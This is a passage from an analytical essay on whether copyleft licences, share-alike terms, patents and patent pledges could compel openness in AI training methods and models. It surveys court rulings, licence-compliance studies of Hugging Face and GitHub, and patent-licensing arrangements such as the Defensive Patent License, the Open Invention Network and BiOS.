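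Even if the licence held up in court, and one licensed file could oblige a company to disclose its whole training set, the company would filter out every file under that licence. It would probably lose very little, because a large model learns from an enormous number of files and few of them matter much individually. The licence would work only if programmers applied it to a great deal of code that models need.

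The other main analysis is *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (2024), by Szkalej and Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. It examines how Creative Commons' share-alike licences apply to AI under EU law. Creative Commons is a nonprofit whose standard licences cover much of the free text and images online. One of its share-alike licences, CC BY-SA, covers the text of Wikipedia.

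Szkalej and Senftleben divide the making of a model into five stages: collecting the data, converting it into a usable format, labelling it, training on it, and the finished model. In the EU, copying a work even briefly into a computer's memory counts as reproduction, so the first four stages are likely to involve acts that copyright covers. The finished model, however, is usually thought to consist of numbers derived from the works and to contain no protected part of any of them. The share-alike condition applies only to "adapted material", which must retain something protected from the original. They conclude that in most cases the licence no longer applies to the finished model.

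A curated dataset contains the works themselves, so anybody who publishes a cleaned and labelled collection of CC BY-SA texts has to pass on the share-alike terms to recipients. Even if cleaning is only a "technical modification", which under the licence never produces adapted material, Szkalej and Senftleben argue that the original terms stay attached to the original works. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, counts CC BY-SA as an open licence and leaves out works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. On this analysis, however, the duty ends with the dataset, so a company could train a closed model on share-alike text and have no licence obligations for the model.

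Szkalej and Senftleben therefore suggest adding a contract, which would work like this:

1. The owner of a work reserves the right to mine it for data, as EU law allows.
2. A company that wants to train on the work now needs permission. The owner grants it if the company promises to release the trained model on share-alike terms, whether or not the model contains anything protected.
3. The company makes everyone who receives the model accept the same terms.
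4. Anyone who builds a service on the model makes its users accept them too, so that the output is also share-alike. The service could refuse to answer a prompt until the user agrees.

Owners could also leave out the last step and ask only for the model. The table shows what each approach would require.

| Terms | Who must release what | What must be true in law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual Copyleft AI licence | The developer: key information about the model's architecture and training data | Training needs permission, and the model counts as a derivative work of the code |
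| CC BY-SA, applied to a dataset | Whoever publishes the dataset: the share-alike works in it, on the same terms | Publishing copies of the works needs permission |
| CC BY-SA, applied to a model | Whoever shares the model: the parts that derive from the works, on the same terms | The weights contain protected parts of the works |
| Reserved rights plus a chain of contracts | The developer: the trained model. Users: their output, if the owner wants it | The reservation is valid, no other exception applies, and everyone in the chain accepted the terms |

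Only the premise in the second row is reasonably secure. The fourth approach has the most demanding terms, but as a contract it can't bind people who haven't agreed to it. Szkalej and Senftleben add that developers may choose other data, and that when share-alike works are a small part of the training data, it will be hard to show that a given output came from those works.

Copyleft licences can also conflict with each other. For example, nobody can lawfully distribute a program that combines code licensed only under version 2 of the GPL with code under version 3. If a model were a derivative work of everything in its training data, a developer who trained it on both kinds of code could not lawfully distribute it, even under an open licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which catalogues licence conflicts between models,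 lists clashes between copyleft families as unresolved and notes that it is unsettled how software licensing patterns apply to models.

### When training needs no permission

A copyright licence can only attach conditions to uses that would otherwise infringe copyright. Under CC BY-SA, users "do not need to comply with its terms and conditions" wherever an exception to copyright applies. Version 3 of the GPL likewise acknowledges fair use. Both licences were meant to give people freedom, so their drafters didn't want them to take away freedoms people already had. If training falls under an exception, the share-alike terms don't apply to it.

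In the United States the relevant exception is fair use. Courts decide it case by case, and the defendant has to prove it. Trial courts issued the main rulings on AI training in 2025 and reached different conclusions.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a legal search tool. The judge rejected its fair use defence. Ross's product arguably competed with Westlaw, and it was not generative AI. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that Ross had long since stopped operating by then because it couldn't afford its legal defence. Ross still appealed, and an appeals court heard the case in December 2025.

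In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge called training a language model on books "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta on training in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. A claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them by torrent continued separately.

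In February 2026, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues wrote in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that the legality of training was still being actively litigated. They noted that the courts and the US Copyright Office both consider whether the new work competes with the original and whether training retains copies of it.

None of these three cases involved copyleft material, and a copyleft author may be in a weaker position than a publisher. Harm to the market for the original is an important factor in fair use, and people who give their code away have few sales to lose. They could cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* to argue that they benefit from their licence conditions in other ways. A company that sells exemptions from the AGPL could also point to lost income. But a programmer whose code is free would probably find it hard to show market harm under *Kadrey*.

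In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. They argued, among other things, that Copilot reproduced their code without the notices their licences require. The judge dismissed most of the claims but let the one for breach of the open-source licences proceed. Because the programmers did not claim ordinary copyright infringement, the case does not settle the question of fair use.

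EU law is more specific. A 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, defined broadly as automated analysis meant to generate information. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions, and copyright owners cannot override it by contract. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act confirms that these rules are relevant to training generative models. A university could therefore train on share-alike works for research even if their authors objected, and a company could do so if the authors had not reserved the right. Szkalej and Senftleben think Creative Commons bans on commercial use fail for the same reason, since those licences also do not apply where an exception does.

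Stober and Dornis argue in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) that training a generative model is fundamentally different from text and data mining, so the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining don't cover it. If they are right, companies training in the EU need permission for nearly everything they train on, and a share-alike licence could attach conditions to that permission. But they acknowledge that theirs is not the prevailing view, and Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) found that public and open-source developers in Europe routinely rely on the exception in Article 4.

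Reserving the right is also difficult. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles image datasets, against a photographer whose picture it had copied. The website that displayed the picture had stated in plain English that automated copying was prohibited. The court held that this statement did not reserve the right because it was not machine-readable when LAION made the copy in 2021.

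If the owner puts the reservation into the CC BY-SA licence, a company can reply that the licence doesn't apply where an exception does, so it can ignore the reservation too. Creative Commons has said that a reservation is possible if it is made outside the licence. Szkalej and Senftleben doubt that an external notice would be enforceable once the work circulates with a licence that contradicts it. They would prefer a new licence written for the purpose.

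Such a licence also burdens the people it is meant to help. Publicly funded European projects prefer Article 4 because they have to publish at least their weights, including for commercial use. Open Future reports that these projects must either use scarce money and computing power to sort through reservations that follow no common standard, or risk serious liability. A large company can afford the sorting more easily. If many authors reserved their rights in order to keep models open, developers who already publish their models could well be the first affected.

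A company may avoid the share-alike condition even if it needs permission to train. The TechnoLlama blog post *Creative Commons and AI training* explains that the licences distinguish between sharing a work and adapting it. The share-alike condition takes effect when someone shares the adapted material. A rival that trains on the lab's CC BY-SA dataset and sells access to the model over the internet has shared neither the dataset nor the model. The AGPL is meant to close this gap for software, but CC BY-SA has no equivalent clause.

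Creative Commons has published guidance for developers who want to follow its licences in training "even in situations where copyright may not require it". It warns them that they will probably be doing more than the law or the licences require, so following share-alike terms in AI training is largely voluntary for now.

### Who owns the weights

The lab could instead put a copyleft licence on its model weights. The rival would then have a strong reason to use the licensed weights, since reproducing them would mean paying for the training run again. But the licence depends on copyright, which may not cover weights.

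*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. The first is that American copyright protects only works with a human author. The Copyright Office refuses to register images that a person obtained only by typing a prompt, which it compares to "instructions to a commissioned artist". Engineers who train a model are in much the same position, because they choose the data and the method but an automated and partly random process sets the billions of weights. They can edit particular behaviours by hand, but that affects only a small part of what the model does.

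The second reason is that weights are functional rather than expressive. Copyright does not cover procedures, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn input into output.

A US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, infringes copyright. Hardly anyone can read object code, a machine produces it, and its whole purpose is to make the computer do something, so it looks like a counterexample to the view that these features rule out copyright. People who download weights also copy the entire file, whereas in most of the cases where courts refused to protect functional parts of software, the defendant had copied only some element, such as an interface, and had written the rest independently.

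Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation. A programmer makes creative choices when writing the source code by hand, and a program called a compiler converts it into object code. The object code therefore still carries something that a person wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any such text.

Photography is only a partial precedent for claiming authorship of model weights. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera had made the image, because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and light. Engineers also arrange a great deal before they start a training run, but they mostly keep whatever improves the model's scores, while a photographer decides how the picture should look. The engineers' work is skilled, but it isn't expression, which supports the objection that weights are functional.

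Developers could also claim the weights as a compilation of their training data. Henderson and Lemley think this claim would be hard to win, because most developers do not own the data and collected it mostly automatically. In 1991 the Supreme Court denied copyright to an ordinary telephone directory because its compilation lacked creativity, and gathering everything available on the internet is not obviously more creative. Careful selection might earn the dataset some protection, but the model wouldn't necessarily be a derivative work of that dataset. A derivative work has to be substantially similar to an original, and a file of weights seldom resembles anything in its training data. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence would face the same difficulty if it relied on treating a model as a derivative work of the code.

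Meta came close to testing the issue in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. Some recipients contested the requests, copies kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms of use.

If weights have no copyright, the lab has only a contract claim against people who accepted its terms, whatever the wording of its licence. The rival would have the same problem if its own weights leaked. It might have a trade-secret claim against whoever took them, but it could not use copyright to stop everyone else from copying them.

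If courts recognised copyright in weights, copyleft could work better for weights than it does for training code, because customers of an online AI service interact with the model itself. If a lab released its weights under AGPL-style terms, a rival selling online access to an improved version could be required to release that version.

Someone would still have to decide what a share-alike licence requires developers to release. The GPL's test, the preferred form for making changes, gives no clear answer for a model, because developers who adapt one usually start from the weights, while anyone who wants to change how it was built needs the training data and code. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that there is still no agreement on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights, or on what a developer must disclose about training. It reports that leading model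 releases therefore use their own licences.

The licence would also have to define a derivative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that "modification" and "linking" have fairly clear meanings for software, while people can build on a model in many more ways. They can train it further, train a second model on its outputs (distillation), or use it as a component of a larger system. Further training is the easiest case for a licence to cover because it starts from a copy of the weights. Distillation is harder because a rival could do it without copying the weights.

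The same paper notes that copyleft licences forbid additional restrictions on derived works. A developer therefore can't release a model under the GPL and also ban particular uses of it, as many want to do. Licences such as Meta's resemble copyleft in that they pass on their restrictions, but they don't require anyone to publish improvements.

### When the weights contain copies

All of this assumes that a model contains no protected part of the works it was trained on, but models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even an eleven-word extract may be protected if it reflects the author's own creative choices. If the weights contain a protected passage from a CC BY-SA work, anyone who distributes the weights also distributes part of that work, and the share-alike terms apply.

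In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce them. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts, and the court held that the model contained copies of them. It also held that the exceptions for text and data mining did not cover those copies. The two first-instance courts applied different national laws to different evidence, so their decisions don't necessarily conflict.

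Szkalej and Senftleben, writing before either decision, thought memorisation too uncertain a basis for routinely enforcing share-alike terms. An author normally can't inspect the training data, and may struggle to prove that a recognisable piece of the work survives in a model's billions of weights. A judge could instead make the developer prove that it doesn't, which would be hard for works that appear all over the internet. Making the model might not count as reproduction at all if the model can evoke a work without retrieving a stored copy, much as a person can imagine a picture.

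Authors might have a stronger claim over a model's output. Szkalej and Senftleben think text produced by an AI service can qualify as adapted material if it contains a protected part of a share-alike work. They suggest that the company running the service might share responsibility for that text, by analogy with EU rulings against The Pirate Bay and against a seller of media players preloaded with links to illegal streams.

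Memorisation would at most give a share-alike claim to authors whose work a model had retained. It is an odd basis for deciding which models must be open, because a developer could avoid the requirement by training its model to memorise less, as developers already try to do for other reasons. A company that lost a case over a memorised passage would also be more likely to filter out the passage or pay damages than to publish its model.

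Henderson and Lemley consider the opposite trick, in which a developer writes some text, makes its model memorise it, and claims copyright in the weights because they contain the text. They find this technically dubious. The claim would also be awkward for companies that have told courts in other cases that memorisation is rare or a bug.

### What happens to licence terms in practice

In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada measured what happens to licence terms as people build on each other's work. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then took 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them, checking that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it. This gave them 136,375 software projects. They recorded the licence at each step and used compatibility rules to flag conflicts.

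Only 3.9% of the share-alike datasets led to a model in the same licence category. The most common licence conflict between dataset and model was a permissively licensed model trained on share-alike data, with 5,208 cases, or 37.4% of the total. From model to application, the share-alike category carried over in 1.7% of cases. Stronger copyleft licences carried over more often at that step, in 25.3% of cases, but few people use them for models. Among the models with a recorded licence, 0.6% had a strong copyleft licence and 62.8% had a permissive one.

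The study found that 35.5% of the links from a model to an application violate the model's licence. This figure depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. The team also ran the analysis with rules from an EU licensing tool and from an earlier study by other researchers. The table gives the share of links in conflict under each set of rules.

| Step | The study's own rules | EU tool | Earlier study |
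| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Jewitt and colleagues prefer their own rules because these cover the special terms of AI licences such as Meta's, which the older rules mostly omit. Such licences account for 84.9% of the conflicts between models and applications. But they also found that these licences commonly let an application's own code carry a different licence, as long as the model's terms come with it, so a project with an MIT licence for its own code has not necessarily broken the model's licence.

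The figures for datasets need even more caution. A conflict is recorded whenever a model drops the share-alike terms of its training data, although on Szkalej and Senftleben's analysis most models never had to keep them. The 3.9% shows that developers don't carry share-alike terms over to their models, but not whether they are ignoring a duty or have correctly concluded that they have none.

In its 2026 audit, the same group checked compliance with permissive licences, which demand very little. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and preserve the copyright notice. The team traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and examined the 28,724 in which all three carried a permissive label. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with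 74.2% of the applications. Of 462 datasets and models from fifteen leading publishers on Hugging Face, only seven (1.5%) met both requirements.

The team then checked whether applications built on the few models with the proper documents kept the notice, and found that 121 of 2,104 (5.75%) did. For models trained on properly documented datasets, the figure was 16 of 58.

Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and warn that people who rely on a bare label may have no valid licence. That seems too strong for most cases, because a developer who labels a model "MIT" would have trouble persuading a court that users had no permission. The 5.75% figure probably also overstates how often people break the rules. Many of the applications may contain no copy of the model, because their code only names it and the user's computer downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. A duty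 to include a notice when redistributing a model would not apply to them. The search also required the original notice word for word, apart from punctuation and capital letters, so it would have missed a credit worded differently.

Still, hardly anyone seems to take care of the licence documents, and the design of the websites may explain much of this. GitHub displays a project as a set of files, and its users expect one called LICENSE. Hugging Face asks developers to name a licence on the model card, the page that describes a model, and most of them do so without adding a licence file.

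Share-alike terms on data would need much better records than model cards now provide. Of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 7.1% named any training dataset in the machine-readable part of the model card. For the other models, an author would have to find out some other way that a developer had used the work before demanding anything in return. The rival in the example publishes no model card, and the Contextual Copyleft AI licence would entitle the lab to a description of the rival's training data only if the lab could first show that the rival had trained on the lab's data.

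## Patent licences and pledges: reaching methods that copyright cannot

A rival can avoid a copyright licence by writing its own code, but it can't avoid a patent that way, because a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers, describe the method itself. American patent law also has no equivalent of fair use.

A patent owner can also attach conditions to the patent's use. In *Open Source Licensing*, a 2007 handbook chapter on applying open-source ideas to biotechnology, Hope points out that the owner can exclude anyone who won't accept the terms, which can include a copyleft-style duty to share improvements. The lab in the running example could patent its training method and let anyone use it for free if they publish their improvements within a year. A rival that kept its improvements secret would have no licence, so its training runs would infringe the patent. No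 major AI lab is known to license a patent this way.

Even if the lab sued and won, it would probably not get the rival's improvements. US courts award at least a reasonable royalty for infringement, and since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) they order an infringer to stop only if money would be inadequate and some other conditions hold. A lab that gives its method away may struggle to show that money is inadequate, so the rival could pay a royalty and keep its improvements secret.

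If the lab only wants to stop others from patenting its method, it doesn't need its own patent. Its paper becomes prior art, meaning work that was public before a patent application and so can't be newly patented. However, the paper doesn't stop the rival from patenting an improvement. Hope thinks patenting a method and licensing it openly may be a more reliable defence than publication alone, but this takes time and money, and claiming ownership can create ill will among the people the lab hopes will use its work.

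### Getting a patent on a training method

The lab should file a patent application before it posts the paper, because the American one-year grace period doesn't help it in Europe. Filing first need not delay publication much, as Google's patents on the transformer show. According to the front page of the US patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), Google filed a provisional application on 23 May 2017 and the full international application on 23 May 2018. A provisional application is an inexpensive placeholder that secures a filing date for a year. The transformer paper came out on 12 June 2017, twenty days after the provisional filing.

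The lab then has to show that its method is the kind of thing a patent can cover. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down patents on using a computer as an intermediary to make sure that both sides of a trade could pay. Under the test it applied, a court first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, such as a method of calculation. If it is, the claim survives only if it adds an "inventive concept" beyond carrying out the idea on a computer in a conventional way.

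Recent American decisions leave room for patents on training methods, even though these methods are mostly mathematics. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that applied ordinary machine learning to scheduling television and live events. It limited its ruling to patents that do not improve the machine learning itself, so the ruling does not exclude a better training method. The US Patent Office went further the same year in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a case about training one model on a series of tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. A panel that included the Office's director withdrew the objection that this was merely an abstract idea. That decision binds patent examiners but not courts.

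AI methods are harder to patent in Europe. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and applicants normally get around this by tying the mathematics to a technical purpose. *Open sourcing AI* (Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde, 2022) explains that patents can therefore protect algorithms and weights, but only as used in a specific technical application. In a 2022 decision (T 702/20), a board of appeal at the European Patent Office refused a patent on a neural network with fewer connections than usual. The applicant argued that the network needed less storage and computation, but the board held that this saving alone was not a technical effect, because a smaller network also learns differently.

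The lab has a better argument than that applicant had, because its method produces a model of the same quality. But a patent limited to, say, training models that recognise objects in images would not stop a rival from using the method to train a chatbot.

### The transformer patents

Google's transformer patent shows that a patent's coverage can depend heavily on how a claim is worded. The original transformer had two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output one piece at a time. OpenAI's GPT models use only a decoder. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, took this to mean that the patent does not cover them.

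The US patent granted in July 2020 doesn't support this. Its first claim requires a decoder that applies self-attention (a calculation of how much each earlier position should count) but mentions no encoder. A later claim adds attention to encoded inputs, which suggests that the first claim doesn't require it. But the first claim does require the decoder to receive a representation of every input, so lawyers could still argue about whether it covers GPT models.

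Nobody seems to have had that argument in court. Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over the patent, which should last until about 2038. Google has not explained why, but there are some plausible reasons. Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde report a view that companies hesitate to litigate over core AI inventions because a court might find their patents invalid. Some of the most likely defendants could also countersue. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports in *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* that Microsoft and Tencent each hold thousands of published patents in generative AI, as does Google's parent company.

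Google patented the transformer but never required other companies to publish their improvements as a condition of using it. The patent also didn't stop them from building on the paper, so in practice the transformer has been as free to use as if Google had never patented it.

### Proving what happens inside a data centre

The lab needs a factual basis for its lawsuit before a court will let it demand the rival's internal records. That evidence might come from a former employee, a job advertisement or a careless remark at a conference. Infringement may be somewhat easier to prove for a patent on the design of a finished model, like Google's, than for one on a training procedure that leaves little trace in the product.

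Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde reported in 2022 that fewer than 1% of some 340,000 groups of AI patents had been involved in litigation. They expected the extent of litigation to become clear only once more AI products were on the market. Many Worlds 2T Innovations has since sued OpenAI over five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). In November 2026 a Texas company accused Anthropic of infringing its patents on attention while training Claude (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). A company that trains models in-house and keeps its methods secret can therefore still be sued, though secrecy may well help it win.

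Companies that publish their designs are easier targets for patent suits, because anyone can compare an open-source design with a patent. A patent owner might never learn of a similar design that a company kept to itself. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is suing Microsoft over Adams Bridge, an open-source chip used in Microsoft's data centres, according to Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* If patent suits in AI become common, they could give companies another reason not to publish.

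The rival could also train its model in a country where the lab has no patent. US law forbids importing a product made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) an appeals court held that the ban covers manufactured goods, not information. Model weights look more like information. Suing is also expensive. A patent case that goes to trial in the United States commonly costs each side millions of dollars, which a large company can afford more easily than a university group.

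### Licences that bind a group of patent owners

Several arrangements use patents to keep technology available. The Defensive Patent License and the Open Invention Network come from open-source software, and the BiOS licence comes from plant biotechnology. In a patent pledge, an owner makes a promise to the public without asking anyone to sign. The table compares what each arrangement requires.

| Arrangement | Main promise | Whom it binds | Duty to share improvements |
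| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive Patent License | To license all one's patents free to everyone else who does the same | Patent owners who join | None |
| Open Invention Network | To license patents free for a listed set of open-source software | Companies that sign, and their affiliates | None |
| BiOS | To share improvements to a licensed technology | Those who take the licence | Yes, with other licensees |
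| Patent pledge | Not to enforce certain patents, or only in certain cases | The owner, as far as courts hold it to its word | Usually none |

*Protecting Open Innovation* (Schultz and Urban, 2012) proposed the Defensive Patent License for open-source developers, many of whom dislike patents and have none to defend themselves with. Members may use their patents to defend themselves but not to attack one another. According to Linux Magazine's *Defensive Patent License Shields Against Infringement Suits*, they have to commit every patent they own, so a company can't contribute a few worthless ones and keep the rest to use against other members. A member can leave after giving notice, but the licences it has already granted continue. The terms also stay with a patent when its owner sells it.

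This is close to copyleft in that people receive a benefit only if they offer the same one to others. However, the benefit is freedom from lawsuits, and a member can keep all its research secret. Few have adopted the licence since its launch in 2014. The best-known adopter is Blockstream, a Bitcoin software company that adopted it in 2016. A member with no patents gives up nothing, but a company with thousands of valuable ones would have to stop using them to sue other members.

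The Open Invention Network asks for much less and has attracted far more members. IBM, Red Hat and other companies founded it in 2005 to protect Linux from patent suits. It has more than 4,100 members, who together hold over 3 million patents, according to Open Invention Network (2026). Microsoft said in 2007 that Linux and other free software infringed 235 of its patents, but it joined the network in 2018.

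Under Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, members license their patents to each other free of charge, but only for the "Linux System", a list of software packages that the network maintains. Members also get a licence to the network's own patents for any product, but lose it if they sue another member over the listed software. Any member can enforce the agreement directly against another, which avoids the dispute in the Vizio case over who may sue. A member can limit its commitment on thirty days' notice, but existing members keep the licences they have.

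How useful this is for AI depends on which packages are listed. In January 2026 the network added more than 650 packages and extended its coverage of Python, the language most AI research is written in. If one of the listed packages included the lab's training method, members could use that package without fear of each other's patents, but the rival's private version would generally fall outside the agreement. When the network expanded the list, it also ended free membership for companies that want the expanded coverage, and existing members have to sign a new agreement to get it.

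BiOS, short for Biological Open Source, comes closest to what the lab wants. Richard Jefferson, the founder of the Australian research institute CAMBIA, describes the aim in *Science as Social Enterprise* as making innovation cheaper for small, local enterprises. In 2005 CAMBIA began licensing tools for genetic engineering, including TransBacter, a way of getting genes into plants with bacteria that the dominant patents did not cover. Licensees could patent and sell the plants they made with the tools, but they had to make any improvements to the tools available to all other licensees.

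The improvements went back through CAMBIA, and this raised doubts among open-source advocates. *Biological Open Source*, a 2006 analysis posted to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, asked whether this "grant-back" restricted users more than copyleft does, and why licensees could not simply offer their improvements to others on the same terms, as programmers do. Under the GPL, programmers who dislike how a project is run can take the code and continue without its founders. It was unclear whether BiOS licensees could do the same.

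BiOS did not become the standard way to license plant biotechnology. TransBacter was less efficient than the established method, so large companies that already had rights to that method had little reason to switch. CAMBIA later put most of its effort into a free patent database, now called The Lens. Similarly, a rival will accept the duty to share in the lab's licence only if the lab's method is clearly better than what the rival can use without that duty.

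### Promises to the public

A patent pledge doesn't require recruiting members. *Patent Pledges* (Contreras, 2015) defines it as a voluntary commitment that a patent holder makes, without direct payment, to the public or a large part of a market to limit how it uses its patents. In 2014 Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its technology "in good faith". Six months later Toyota opened nearly 5,700 patents on hydrogen fuel cells. Contreras's public database later grew to more than 300 pledges.

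Contreras sorts patent pledges by motive. Some patent owners want others to adopt a technology they favour, as Google and IBM did when they promised not to use hundreds of patents against open-source software. Others want to advance a shared goal, satisfy regulators or do some public good that also improves their image. Contreras argues that courts should enforce a pledge if the patent owner made it to get others to rely on it, since companies may invest heavily because of it.

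Contreras also warns that people may not know about a pledge, the patent owner may withdraw it, and a new owner may ignore it. Contreras proposed a public register to deal with these problems. Maracke and Metzger, who compare American and German law, call the legal status of pledges "ambiguous and almost unpredictable".

Moderna's Covid-19 pledge illustrates the risk that a company will withdraw a promise not to enforce its patents. In October 2020 Moderna said that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against other makers of vaccines for the disease. In March 2022 it limited the promise to 92 poorer countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech. The World Health Organization did not declare the emergency over until May 2023.

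The High Court in London ruled on Moderna's pledge in July 2024. The press release containing the pledge ended with the usual warning that "forward-looking statements" are not promises, which American companies add to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. The judge held that this warning allowed Moderna to change its mind, so there was no contract. He also found no evidence that Pfizer and BioNTech had relied on the pledge. According to the ruling, quoted in JUVE Patent's *Moderna takes first win in UK trials with Pfizer and BioNTech*, the two companies had "non-contractual consent" until 7 March 2022 and owed damages for what they did afterwards.

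Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, objects that the warning almost certainly played no part in Moderna's original plan. Contreras also thinks reliance should have been easy to prove, because Pfizer would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to pay Moderna. The ruling still protected everything Pfizer and BioNTech did before the withdrawal. But a company that spends two years building products around a pledged AI method would want to know that it can keep using the method.

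The lab can reduce this risk by choosing the form of its promise carefully. In *Patent pledges as portfolio management tools*, Contreras (2025) distinguishes one-sided promises not to sue, two-sided commitments and public licences. A public licence that states its duration and binds later owners would leave a court much less to interpret than a press release would.

OpenAI's pledge is much looser. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company promises to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't threaten it, help others to do so or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". OpenAI doesn't define harm, so the exception arguably covers a successful competitor. The pledge matters little so far, since OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025 by WIPO's count, mostly on product features.

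Google's Open Patent Non-Assert Pledge is a more useful model for the lab. Google promises not to use certain patents against people who develop, distribute or use free or open-source software, unless they attack Google first. According to Google's *Patent Programs*, the promise survives the sale of the patents. Because the pledge covers only open-source software, Google can still sue companies that use the same inventions in closed products. The lab could make a similar pledge to anyone who publishes their work on the method. Universities and open projects could then use the method safely without signing anything, while the rival that does not publish would still need permission.

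### Asking for improvements in return

Patent and competition law restrict what an owner may demand for a licence. In the United States, an owner who uses a patent to gain power beyond the patent's proper scope commits patent misuse, and courts will not enforce the patent until the misuse and its effects have ended. In *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969), the Supreme Court held that an owner may not insist on royalties for products that don't use the patent. A lab that demanded all of a rival's research in return for one training method would risk a similar objection. The Court has also barred royalties for use after a patent expires, so the lab would be wise to end any duty to publish that it imposes on licensees when the patent ends.

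Demanding rights to improvements on the patented invention itself is easier to defend. In *Transparent-Wrap v. Stokes & Smith* (1947), the Supreme Court held that requiring the licensee of a packaging machine to hand over any patents on improvements was not automatically misuse, though it could still break competition law in some circumstances. American competition authorities now weigh the effects of such terms case by case and are less worried if the licensee can keep using its improvements and license them to others.

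EU law makes a similar distinction. A block exemption shields many technology licences from competition law if the companies' market shares are at most 20% combined for competitors, or 30% each for other companies. The 2014 version did not cover terms that make licensees transfer their improvements to the patent owner or license them exclusively to it. That version expired at the end of April 2026, and the European Commission's draft replacement, published in September 2025, kept the rule. A term outside the exemption may still be legal, but it needs its own assessment.

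The lab's licence would probably fall on the safer side of these rules, since the rival would keep its improvements and everyone could use them. Hope expects open-source licensing to raise no competition problem in principle, because it helps competition. But the Commission distrusts exclusive grant-backs because companies have less reason to improve a technology if they must give the improvement away. A duty to publish could weaken that incentive just as much, because it removes the rival's head start.

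### What happened when patent terms loosened

The best evidence on how patent terms affect later research comes from genetically engineered mice. Harvard researchers engineered the OncoMouse to develop cancer readily, and Harvard patented it in 1988. The chemical company DuPont held exclusive rights to it and owned a patent on another tool, Cre-lox, which lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont's terms made it hard for scientists to share the mice with colleagues, and the company also asked for part of the revenue from any product they discovered with the mice.

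In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, negotiated agreements with DuPont for both technologies. The agreements let academic researchers use the mice without paying and share them with each other, while companies still needed a commercial licence. Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). They counted how often later papers cited the papers that first described each mouse, then compared the counts for mice covered by the agreements with those for laboratory mice the agreements did not affect.

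Citations to the affected mice rose significantly relative to the others. Much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with a given mouse before. The new papers also covered a wider range of topics, so researchers were trying new directions as well as doing more of the same work.

The comparison accounts for growth in mouse research that would have happened anyway. But the agreements also made the mice easier to obtain, and the comparison can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the patent terms. A training method needs no breeding or shipping, so loosening a patent on one might have a smaller effect. The study also counts academic papers, so it provides little evidence on whether companies would publish more.

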